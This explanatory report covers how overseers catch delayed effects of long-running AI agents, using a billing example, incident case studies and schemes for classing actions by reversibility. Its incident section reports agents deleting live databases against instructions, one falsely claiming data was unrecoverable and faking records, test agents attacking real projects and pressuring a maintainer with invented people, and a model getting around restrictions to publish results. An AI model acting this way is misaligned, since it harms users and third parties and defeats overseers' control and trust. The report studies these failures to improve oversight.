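# Overseeing Long-Running AI Agents Whose Earlier Actions Are Still Unfolding

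## What does it mean to oversee an agent whose effects arrive late?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. The model alone only takes in and produces text, but tools let it change things outside itself. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model with tools that let it act, such as by running code, sending messages to other agents, or calling an API, an interface through which one program uses another.

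The harness is ordinary software that connects the model to its tools. It gives the model an instruction and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured request that names one tool and fills in the details, for example to set account 1047 to a new plan. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model receives next, and the model then produces another call. This repeats until the model gives a final answer instead of a call or someone stops it. A run is one continuous stretch of this work, from the instruction to the last action. In some runs, the main agent gives parts of the task to other agents, called sub-agents.

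The overseer is whoever can halt the agent and repair what it has done, such as a person at a screen or an on-call team alerted by a monitoring program. Overseeing a chatbot mostly means reading its answer before using it. An agent, however, gives its final answer after it has acted, and some of its actions will have left pending effects, which are consequences that have started but not finished.

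### One night's work

Suppose a company asks an agent on Monday evening to move 2,000 customers to a new billing plan before morning. A real company's timetable would be more complicated.

| Time | What the agent does | When the effect becomes final |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 22:00–22:30 | Reads 2,000 customer records and saves a copy of each customer's old terms | Never: reading changes nothing |
| Mon 22:30 | Writes the new price table | Mon 22:45, when the agent starts copying prices from it into accounts |
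| Mon 22:45–Tue 00:45 | Updates the accounts, 1,000 an hour | Tue 06:00, when the e-mails prompt customers to look at them |
| Tue 01:00 | Queues 2,000 e-mails that announce the price | Tue 06:00, when the mail server sends them |
| Tue 02:00 | Charges 2,000 cards | Thu 02:00, when the payments settle |

The run ends at 02:15 on Tuesday, when the agent reports that it has finished. The e-mails go out three hours and 45 minutes later. The payments settle almost two days after the run ends, and the company can cancel them until then.

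Suppose also that the agent made one mistake. At 22:30 it entered a monthly price of $49 instead of the $39 in the instruction, and every later step copied the error.

### How long agents now work

The best-known figures on agents and long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They measure the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task would take a person, rather than how long the model runs. METR researchers introduced this measure, called the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put OpenAI's model o3 at around 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months, with a possible speed-up since 2024. Before METR's November 2026 update, its chart showed the time horizon of the best models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows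 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. It reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators pay professionals to attempt most of the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. They then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time, and the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of, say, 25 hours would therefore describe how hard the work is rather than how long the agent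 takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent were five times faster, for illustration, it would finish a 25-hour task in five hours. It could then make decisions overnight that would have taken a person more than three working days, with colleagues around to notice problems.

Any single time-horizon estimate is imprecise. In May METR warned that its tasks at the time could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated Claude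 Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

The 50% success rate matters at least as much to an overseer. In the same note, METR warned that tasks shorter than an agent's horizon are not necessarily fit to delegate, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Changing what 2,000 people pay is plausibly work of that kind. METR added that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more labour. There is also reason to expect agents to perform worse on tasks with delayed outcomes. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. According to Newsroom America, it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined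 or slow to confirm. The billing change is slow to confirm because its payments settle on Thursday.

Measurements of actual running time give much smaller numbers, though they are older. Anthropic timed its coding agent, Claude Code, from when it started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn, and then shortened a little. These figures cover one product, and Anthropic mentions other, multi-agent systems that work on their own for hours. Today's longest runs are probably longer, but it is hard to infer how much longer from METR's trend, because the increase Anthropic saw was smooth and did not jump when new models came out.

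The length of a run in minutes is a poor guide to how much there is to oversee. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 22 minutes and 98 actions. The two actions that mattered were the renaming and the misdirected message, the only ones that changed anything outside the agent.

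### Three kinds of lag

Effects arrive late for different reasons, and the reason determines where an overseer can look for them.

Some operations, such as a queued e-mail or a settling payment, are still in progress because they take time by design. Normally there is a record of them with a due time. An overseer who knows that the mail queue exists can open it at 03:00 and read what will go out at 06:00. It is harder to know about every such queue, especially after the run is over. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Always-On Agents* that engineers usually build and test agents as if each task were a closed episode, after which the agent resets and its past stops mattering. But a partly completed purchase remains in progress after the agent resets. Agents also lose track of such operations. Wang and colleagues cite a simulated vending business in which every model tested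 had runs that went wrong because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops.

A hidden defect differs because the change is complete and only its discovery is late. Examples are the $49 in the price table and a backup that lacks a column, which may go unnoticed until somebody needs the backup. Hidden defects have no due time and surface when something uses them, which can be long after the run. Ding and colleagues give the example of a stored credential that still grants access after its owner meant it to lapse. But a hidden defect exists from the start, so a check could find it at any moment.

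Wang and colleagues measured this kind of lag within runs by tracing 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering benchmark questions, back to the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a billing run of four and a quarter hours, a fault with that timing would enter at about 22:46 and show at about 01:37, after the agent had changed every account and queued every e-mail. Some caution is warranted because an AI model, Claude, did the annotation and rated its own confidence as only medium in 55 of the 95 cases. But human annotators had independently marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of those the fault Claude identified came earlier than the mistake the humans had marked.

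Other people and systems also react. A customer reads the e-mail and cancels, or a partner's software picks up the new price and adjusts its own. At 03:00 these reactions haven't happened yet, so an overseer can only forecast them. The company also can't cancel a customer's decision to leave the way it can cancel an e-mail. The wrong price starts as a hidden defect, then leads to queued messages and pending charges, and finally to reactions from 2,000 people.

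### Four moments and the intervention window

Any action has four moments that matter to an overseer. The decision is when the agent issues the tool call. The commitment point is the moment after which nobody can cancel the effect or exactly undo it. First visibility is when a sign of a problem first appears somewhere the overseer could see it. The response is when the overseer's countermeasure takes effect.

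Only the decision has a fixed place in the order. When an agent deletes the sole copy of a file, decision and commitment happen at the same time. Such actions seem rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as an example. However, it had to score each call separately and could not see how calls combine. For example, writing one cell of a price table looks harmless in isolation.

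Let *C* be the time from decision to commitment, *D* the time from decision until the overseer notices the problem, and *R* the time from noticing until the response takes effect. An intervention prevents the effect only if

*D* + *R* < *C*.

The overseer rarely controls *C*, but can change *D* by checking sooner and *R* by having the means to respond ready.

The intervention window is the time from the first sign of a problem to the commitment point. The overseer has to notice the sign and respond within that time. If the first sign comes after the commitment point, the window is negative and even an immediate response is too late.

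With the wrong price, the overseer's window depends on where the overseer looks, even though the agent does the same thing in each case. Measured from 22:30 on Monday, *C* is seven and a half hours for the e-mails and 51 and a half hours for the payments. If a program checks the price table against the approved price as soon as the agent writes the table, the first sign appears at 22:30 and all of *C* is available. Without that check, the first sign might be a complaint at 06:20 on Tuesday, which leaves a window of minus 20 minutes for the e-mails and 43 hours and 40 minutes for the payments.

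### What an overseer can still catch

**At 23:00** the agent has been updating accounts for 15 minutes and has changed 250 of them. No e-mails or charges have gone out yet. If an overseer starts halting the run now and needs ten minutes to do it, about 417 accounts will have the wrong price when it stops. Restoring them from the saved copy undoes everything the agent has done.

That assumes the copy is sound. Suppose the agent saved the name of each customer's old plan but left out individual discounts, and no other record of them exists. The company then loses each discount when the agent overwrites the account. By 23:00 it has lost up to 250 discounts, and it loses up to 17 more each minute the run continues. With this defective backup, the commitment point for an account is when the agent updates it instead of 06:00 on Tuesday, yet the agent's visible progress would look the same.

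**At 05:30** the run has been over for more than three hours, so there is no agent left to halt. All 2,000 accounts are wrong, and the e-mails will go out at 06:00. An engineer at a desk can stop them by clearing the mail queue, which takes five minutes. If the monitor has to wake somebody who then needs 40 minutes to log in and find the queue, the response comes at 06:10, after the e-mails have gone. That person would have needed the alarm by 05:20. Restoring the accounts at 1,000 an hour would take until 07:30, well past their commitment point in the timetable. But the e-mails prompt customers to look at their accounts, so clearing the queue also gives more time to restore the accounts.

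**At 09:00** the e-mails have been out for three hours. The company can send a correction, but that doesn't remove the original e-mails, and some customers may already have cancelled. The payments don't settle for another 41 hours. If the payment company accepts 20 cancellations a minute, stopping all 2,000 payments takes an hour and 40 minutes, so starting before 00:20 on Thursday would prevent the $20,000 overcharge.

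### Interrupt, roll back, judge

The overseer of such a run has three decisions to make, usually on incomplete information.

One decision is whether to interrupt the agent. Halting at 23:00 prevents more damage than halting later, but it leaves 250 customers on the new plan and 1,750 on the old one. If the alarm is false, the halt itself has caused the harm. There was a safe stopping point, where halting leaves nothing harmful half done, at 22:40, and there will be another at 00:50.

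Another question is what to roll back, and in what order. Rollback means returning to an earlier state by restoring a saved one, reversing actions or compensating for them. At 05:30 the e-mails come first because they commit first, even though the charges involve more money. Resetting the agent to its state at 22:29 would not change the accounts, the queue or the charges, because they are all in other systems.

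The overseer must also judge the work, often before any outcome is visible. At 02:15 the agent reports success, no customer has complained, and every tool call has returned without an error. Waiting until Thursday would show whether the work was correct, but too late to be useful. The record of the run may already be enough to judge it. Wang and colleagues found that 72% of their failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, and that in 88% of those, roughly 60 runs, no agent acted on it. The billing run would have been one of them, because its log contains the instruction with $39 and, half an hour later, the tool call with $49.

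## What do incident reports show about the time there is to step in?

The billing run followed a timetable, with hours between most of the agent's actions and the moment they became final. Real incidents are less predictable. Some agents did all their damage in under two minutes, while others worked for days before anyone looked. More than once, the people involved were wrong about whether they could still undo what had happened. Seven cases made public between July 2025 and September 2026 are documented well enough to reconstruct at least part of the timeline.

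### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of its systems for testing. Founder Jer Crane wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the live database and its backups, and a single API call deleted both in nine seconds.

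Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. On Saturday morning people came to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Firms that had signed up in the last three months were missing from the backup, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix.

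Railway responded the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the API carried out such deletions immediately with no way to undo them, while the same deletion on Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their systems, was delayed by 48 hours. Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, but the agent's call had made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the database and has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

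Some of the apparent conflict between the two accounts arises because Crane wrote his before the recovery. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, for ABC News, that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the data was restored within 30 minutes of their making contact on Sunday. It is less clear when Cooper first knew. In his Saturday post, Crane quoted a reply from Cooper and then complained that Cooper had not responded in public, but on Sunday Crane wrote that Cooper had stepped in as soon as he found out. The accounts also differ on permissions. Crane wrote that every Railway access token has full powers, whereas Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds and says that this one had the broadest permissions.

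In the notation of the previous section, *D* was at most ten minutes and *R* was about two days. The repair took half an hour, so nearly all of *R* was spent reaching someone who could do it. Crane had good reason to think that *C* was nine seconds, but the database had not passed its commitment point because there were off-site copies. Saturday's car collections had a separate commitment point, and Railway's repair came a day too late for them.

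Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a Railway customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong volume through the same API, and asked whether any copy survived. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps disaster copies whether or not a customer sets up backups, so this customer's data may have been recoverable too. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, which probably helped him reach the right person.

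### A deletion that the agent wrongly called permanent

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything, and by SaaStr's count had warned it eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

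The dates come from Lemkin's posts, which The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reproduces. He reported the deletion on 18 July. In one post he asked whether Replit had deleted the database since his last session, so he probably discovered the loss when he came back to the project rather than while watching the agent work.

The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. On 19 July he found that the rollback worked. A Replit spokesperson quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) said that the agent had hallucinated the answer and that checkpoints (saved states of the project) had reversed the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already said that a rollback includes database changes. According to SaaStr, the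 agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject.

The deletion therefore had not reached its commitment point when Lemkin found it. The larger danger was the agent's false report that the data were gone, which SaaStr says nearly prevented the recovery. An owner who believes such a report might start rebuilding on top of what is left, or let the saved versions expire. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the claim. Checking the documentation would have shown within minutes that the data could be recovered.

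Lemkin's second complaint, which attracted less attention, was that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. He later described a database of 4,000 fictional people. A user who checked less carefully might have built on the fake records for weeks without noticing the defects.

Within 72 hours of the incident, Replit announced that it would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. It also gave the agent access to Replit's documentation so the agent could tell users what a rollback covers.

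### Two losses known from Reddit

The third case comes from a developer's July 2026 Reddit post, retold in Russian in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to its live database, with permission to run commands and fix problems. The agent ran a database tool that needs a scratch database it can empty and rebuild, but gave it the live database, which the tool then emptied.

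The reset affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries on software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the old instructions the tool used to rebuild the database did not include them. Antipov says the whole episode took ten minutes. The agent noticed the problem first and wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed and took the blame. The developer recovered part of the data from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site and fill in the rest again.

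Unlike the agent in the Replit case, this one reported promptly and accurately, but only after the reset. An honest agent shortens *D*, which helps only if there is still something to save when the report arrives.

The fourth case has the weakest evidence, a single Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. If the account is right, the agent deleted about 468 files a second, and stopping it after 30 seconds would have saved about 34,000 files, assuming a steady pace. The PocketOS deletion was a single call, so it could not have been stopped partway.

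### Test agents that acted on real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates what AI models could do in a cyberattack. In July 2026 it tested seven models in 122 runs of a security challenge inside a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' cyber-misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents took action against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project through a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer has to accept. The agent also invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

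The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected it up to three days later, on the morning of the 28th, when it flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff started reading the agent's record within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. According to Red Sky Alliance's summary of AISI's findings, the agent spent 34 hours trying to get its code into the project. AISI says it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

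The runs continued to have effects after they ended. The agents had left material on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and had sent messages that people might still open. AISI worked with GitHub to remove the remaining material and notify the users who had been contacted. One agent had also left public notes offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents on the same challenge found and used these, so they would have continued the first agent's work even if an overseer had halted only that agent.

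AISI did not control the commitment point either, because the malicious code would have become part of the project whenever the maintainer, a stranger to AISI, accepted it. For up to three days, nobody at AISI knew that the maintainer had this decision to make. There was still time to step in because the maintainer was cautious.

Anthropic found three comparable cases in its own security tests and disclosed them on 30 July. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company it was supposed to attack. In another case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers download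 code. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) adds that one of the three cases went undetected for months.

The package is the clearest example of a delayed effect. Uploading it harms nobody directly, but it can do damage on any computer once the owner installs it, whenever that happens. Removing it from PyPI doesn't help computers that already have it.

### A result that outsiders had already copied

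The last case did little harm, but its aftermath is unusually easy to trace. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had it attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate, the setting that controls how much a model changes at each training step. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat tool, but it followed the contest's rules and opened a pull request on GitHub.

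The agent needed about an hour to get past the restrictions that should have kept its results inside the company. That hour was the time to step in, because the instruction was on record, the attempts were under way and nothing had yet left the company. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly once it was public, but other participants had already read it and used the method, and six successive record submissions cite it. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Claude had read the pull request and built on it.

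OpenAI could close the request, but anyone who had read it would still know the method. Published information reaches its commitment point roughly when the first outsider reads it, which may be minutes after posting. The information here was a useful training technique, but customer data or unreleased research would have leaked in the same way.

After this and similar episodes, OpenAI paused access to the model, which protected later runs but had no effect on the pull request. It trained the model to retain instructions over long runs and built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it, then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It saw no further serious circumvention in the several weeks between the restart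 and its report of 20 July.

### Too fast to interrupt, or too quiet to notice

| Incident | When the effect became final | Who noticed, and when | What came back | Delayed effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Not before the rollback | The user, apparently on returning to work | The database, by the next day | Only the fake records |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Apparently at once; in fact off-site copies survived | The founder, within ten minutes | The database, after about two days | Yes: failed car collections, wrong billing |
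| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | At once, for data without a copy | The agent, within about ten minutes | Part of the data | No |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Over 103 seconds, for files without a copy | Not established | Not established | No |
| AISI's test, July 2026 | Whenever a maintainer or recipient acted | AISI's security team, up to three days in | Runs ended within an hour; GitHub helped clear the remains | Yes |
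| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | At the break-in; for the package, at each installation | Anthropic, in one case after months | Not established | Yes, for the package |
| OpenAI's pull request, disclosed July 2026 | When outsiders read it | OpenAI, soon after posting | Nothing: outsiders kept the method | Yes |

Three of the cases, PocketOS, Opus 5 and the 48,218 files, were too fast for anybody to interrupt in practice. Someone watching the screen and ready to act might halt a 103-second deletion partway through, but nobody is likely to catch a single nine-second call. Better alarms would have changed little at PocketOS, where the founder raised the alarm within ten minutes anyway. There could have been time to step in before the call took effect if Railway's API had held the deletion back, as its dashboard did. The off-site copy made it possible to step in afterwards, once PocketOS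 and the right people at Railway were talking to each other.

In AISI's and Anthropic's tests, there was plenty of time to step in, but slow detection used it up. AISI responded quickly, and if an alert had come an hour into the activity, the same response would have ended the runs within two hours of the start. A policy of delaying deletions would not have helped, because the agents deleted nothing that mattered. The Replit case is partly similar, in that nobody seems to have been watching when the agent acted, but the delay did little harm because the checkpoints survived.

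The best-known incidents are poor examples of delayed effects. In the Replit, Opus 5 and 48,218-file cases, the main effect was complete within seconds or minutes, and only the discovery or the repair came later. PocketOS is mixed, since the deletion was immediate but the missed bookings and faulty bills followed over days. The best examples are the malicious pull request, the package on PyPI and OpenAI's published result. In each, an outsider still had to accept the change, install the package or read the post before the effect was complete. Unlike a company with a queued e-mail, the overseer had no record of when that step was due.

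### What the reports leave out

Seven incidents cannot show how often agents cause harm. Of these sources, only AISI gives the total number of runs, 122, alongside the failures. Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because AISI had switched off safety filters and, in a number of runs, a faulty prompt told the agent in effect that no solution existed within the rules. The runs were also not independent, since later agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible is based on a known total, but most of those irreversible calls were presumably what the user wanted.

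Near misses rarely reach the public. OpenAI mentions one in passing, in which its model responded to shell commands that kept hanging by issuing a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command happened to time out. The incident became public only because OpenAI was writing about safeguards. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which suggests that the outcome would have been very different with a slightly less careful maintainer.

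Recoveries that drew little attention are also hard to find. In a Replit forum thread, *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*, a user describes learning from the agent that every table was empty, apparently since an earlier database migration. The user had copies elsewhere and posted mainly to warn others. Some reports don't give the outcome. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo wrote that an agent asked to analyse a connection error had deleted a disk with about 400 MB of database backups. The customer later marked the thread as solved, though nobody had replied, and may have recovered the data or given up.

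Public reports probably favour fast deletions because a deleted database is obvious, has an exact time and makes a good headline. If an agent removes a discount from a customer's account in March, the customer might not complain until June, and whoever handles the complaint may never connect it with the agent. If reports are skewed this way, they understate delayed harm in particular, and the share of sudden deletions among these cases is weak evidence of their share in practice.

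Larger collections do not solve this. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, a company that sells data-security software, counts 188 cases of damage that involved no attacker. Such a list is useful for finding first-hand accounts, but the total cannot replace them, because one widely shared story can easily appear several times and corrections may never reach the list. The PocketOS incident shows how an entry can come to need correcting. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, records "significant data loss". That was a fair reading of Crane's first post, but the recovery made it out of date within days.

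The most detailed reports come from organisations describing their own failures, and these organisations have their own reasons to publish or withhold information. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected the AI developers of using the July incidents to advertise how powerful their models were. Independent review should help. Anthropic has given METR access to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents, for an investigation lasting eight weeks at first, and AISI plans to have METR review its own case.

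Searching old records may reveal more than waiting for complaints. After its incident, AISI began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that had gone unnoticed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had by then scanned around 40,000 transcripts containing close to four million messages. This kind of audit can find agents whose actions never set off an alarm, and because the number of transcripts searched is known, auditors can calculate how often they found the behaviour.

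## Which actions can be undone, and can the others be held back?

In the PocketOS and Replit cases, people believed for a day or more that a deletion was permanent when it was still reversible. An overseer who knows in advance which actions are reversible can let those run and concentrate on the rest. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort everything an agent can do into four classes:

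- Some actions do not change the world at all, such as reading a file or querying a database.
- A reversible action *a* has an exact inverse *a*⁻¹, so that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. Creating a file and deleting it is an example.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but some further action leaves things acceptable, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays a fee.
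- After an irreversible action no compensation exists, or it costs too much. Deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible.

They call the first class "idempotent", which is confusing because programmers use that word for any action that has the same result whether it is done once or twice. For example, setting an account's price to $49 is idempotent in that sense, but it still overcharges the customer if the correct price is lower.

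Zhai and colleagues consider a user who changes the instruction partway through a run, so that it conflicts with something the agent has already done. Under their cost principle, the remedy depends on the action. If the action changed nothing, no remedy is needed, and if it was reversible, running the inverse is enough. If it was compensable, someone has to compensate for its effects, however capable the agent is. If it was irreversible, nothing the agent does can fully satisfy the new instruction. The same applies when an overseer discovers a mistake.

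Each case of the proof restates one of the definitions, so no experiment could refute the principle. It is useful mainly as a reminder that a better model cannot unsend an e-mail, and that the remaining improvements come from changing the tools or putting the irreversible steps last. But the principle assumes the action has already been taken, and a better planner might never have taken it. The classes also don't rank actions by how long they take to repair. Restoring 2,000 billing accounts exactly takes two hours, while sending 2,000 corrections takes a few minutes, though the customers will still have read the first e-mail.

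### The billing run, classified

| Step | While the effect is pending | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customer records | No change to the world | The same |
| Save a copy of the old terms | Reversible: delete the copy | The same |
| Write the price table | Reversible until Mon 22:45: correct the price | Correcting the table is no longer enough, because the accounts need restoring too |
| Update the accounts | Reversible until Tue 06:00: restore from the copy | Compensable: restore, and explain to customers who have looked |
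| Queue the e-mails | Reversible until Tue 06:00: clear the queue | Compensable: send a correction |
| Charge the cards | Reversible until Thu 02:00: cancel the payments | Compensable: refund the $10 |

Some of these entries are debatable. Zhai and colleagues give a settled payment as an example of an irreversible action, but a refund corrects a $10 overcharge well enough for most purposes. The account updates from the first section are irreversible from the start because the backup is defective.

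*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a stricter test for exact restoration. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, whoever took the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS case failed the second condition because only Railway could restore the existing copy. Such cases belong to the paper's fifth class, "hard to recover". The pending card charges probably fail the third condition, because many banks show customers pending payments immediately. On this test, the charges are compensable from 02:00 on Tuesday.

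### A ratio that counts tools

Zhai and colleagues summarise a task by its reversibility ratio:

ρ = (available tools whose actions change nothing or are reversible) / (all available tools)

Suppose the billing agent has six tools, one for each row of the table. If queueing e-mails and charging cards count as compensable, because they eventually become so, ρ is 4/6, or about 0.67. If they count as reversible, because the company can cancel them for hours, ρ is 1. Zhai and colleagues treat the ratio as known before the run starts, but here it depends on how soon somebody checks the agent's actions.

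The ratio also ignores how often the agent uses each tool. Adding four unused search tools would raise ρ from 0.67 to 0.80 without making anything safer. Zhai and colleagues infer from their principle that a run of *n* actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* with unavoidable costs. That holds only if the agent uses the compensable and irreversible tools at least in proportion to their number. By 00:45 the billing agent has made 6,001 calls, assuming one per customer for each of reading, saving and updating. The formula predicts at least 2,000 such actions by then, but there have been none. The ratio doesn't account for the stakes either, so an e-mail to one colleague counts the same as an e-mail to every customer. Counting tools could not have identified the two actions that mattered in the "Alex Turner" run.

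Zhai and colleagues' results only partly support the ratio. They ran agents on three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, and varied the tools to get four ratios. Partway through, the user changed the instruction. An AI judge then scored the outcome from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared an agent that repaired its earlier work with one that had known the final instruction from the start. The repairing agent scored 0.19 points lower at a ratio of 1, 0.77 lower at 0.75, 0.68 lower at 0.5 and 0.44 lower at 0.25. (Their text gives the last gap as 0.87, which doesn't match the scores they report.) The gap was larger when the agent had any compensable or irreversible tools, but it did not widen further when the agent had more of them.

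The timing of the new instruction had a clearer effect. In 8,400 runs with a scripted stand-in for the language model, the repairing agent discarded no work if the instruction came before any compensable or irreversible action, and an average of 2.1 actions if it came after all of them. A list of what the agent has done so far and what can still be cancelled is therefore more useful to an overseer than a ratio calculated beforehand.

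### Reversibility that runs out

An overseer can cancel a queued e-mail until it is sent, and can restore deleted data until the last backup expires. These deadlines can be known in advance, but an action can become impossible to undo earlier, and without notice, if other people's work comes to depend on it.

Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, and then someone else edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved version removed both edits in all four variants they tried. A three-way merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. They saw the same problem in a database, where deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so a check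 comparing the two would have passed. In the billing run, a customer who changes their address at 03:00 loses the change if the company restores the whole account record at 05:30.

A class is therefore more useful with a condition or a deadline attached. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that vets an agent's calls and treats some actions as reversible only while a stated condition holds. Before each call, the program checks the condition against the current database. This shows whether the action is reversible now, but that is of limited help to an overseer who may not look for another five hours. Waghmare and Sufi's format for describing tools has an optional field for the undo window, which would show the overseer when the commitment point falls.

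### Harmless steps that add up

Classifying actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage. It reads application logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to the team's Slack channel. Reading logs is necessary, summarising changes nothing, and telling the team is expected. But if the summary includes the key, people without authority to see it now have it, and deleting the message will not undo the disclosure.

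Kang and colleagues rate each step's reversibility from 0 to 1 and give a sequence of actions the score of its least reversible step. This works when one step is irreversible in itself, but it can fail when each step is reversible only because of something another step destroys. Suppose an agent deletes an old backup because the live database makes it redundant, and then resets the live database because there is a backup. Each step looked recoverable to whoever wrote the labels. Kang and colleagues' program rechecks the current state before every call, so it could catch the reset, but only if somebody had written down that resetting the database requires a backup.

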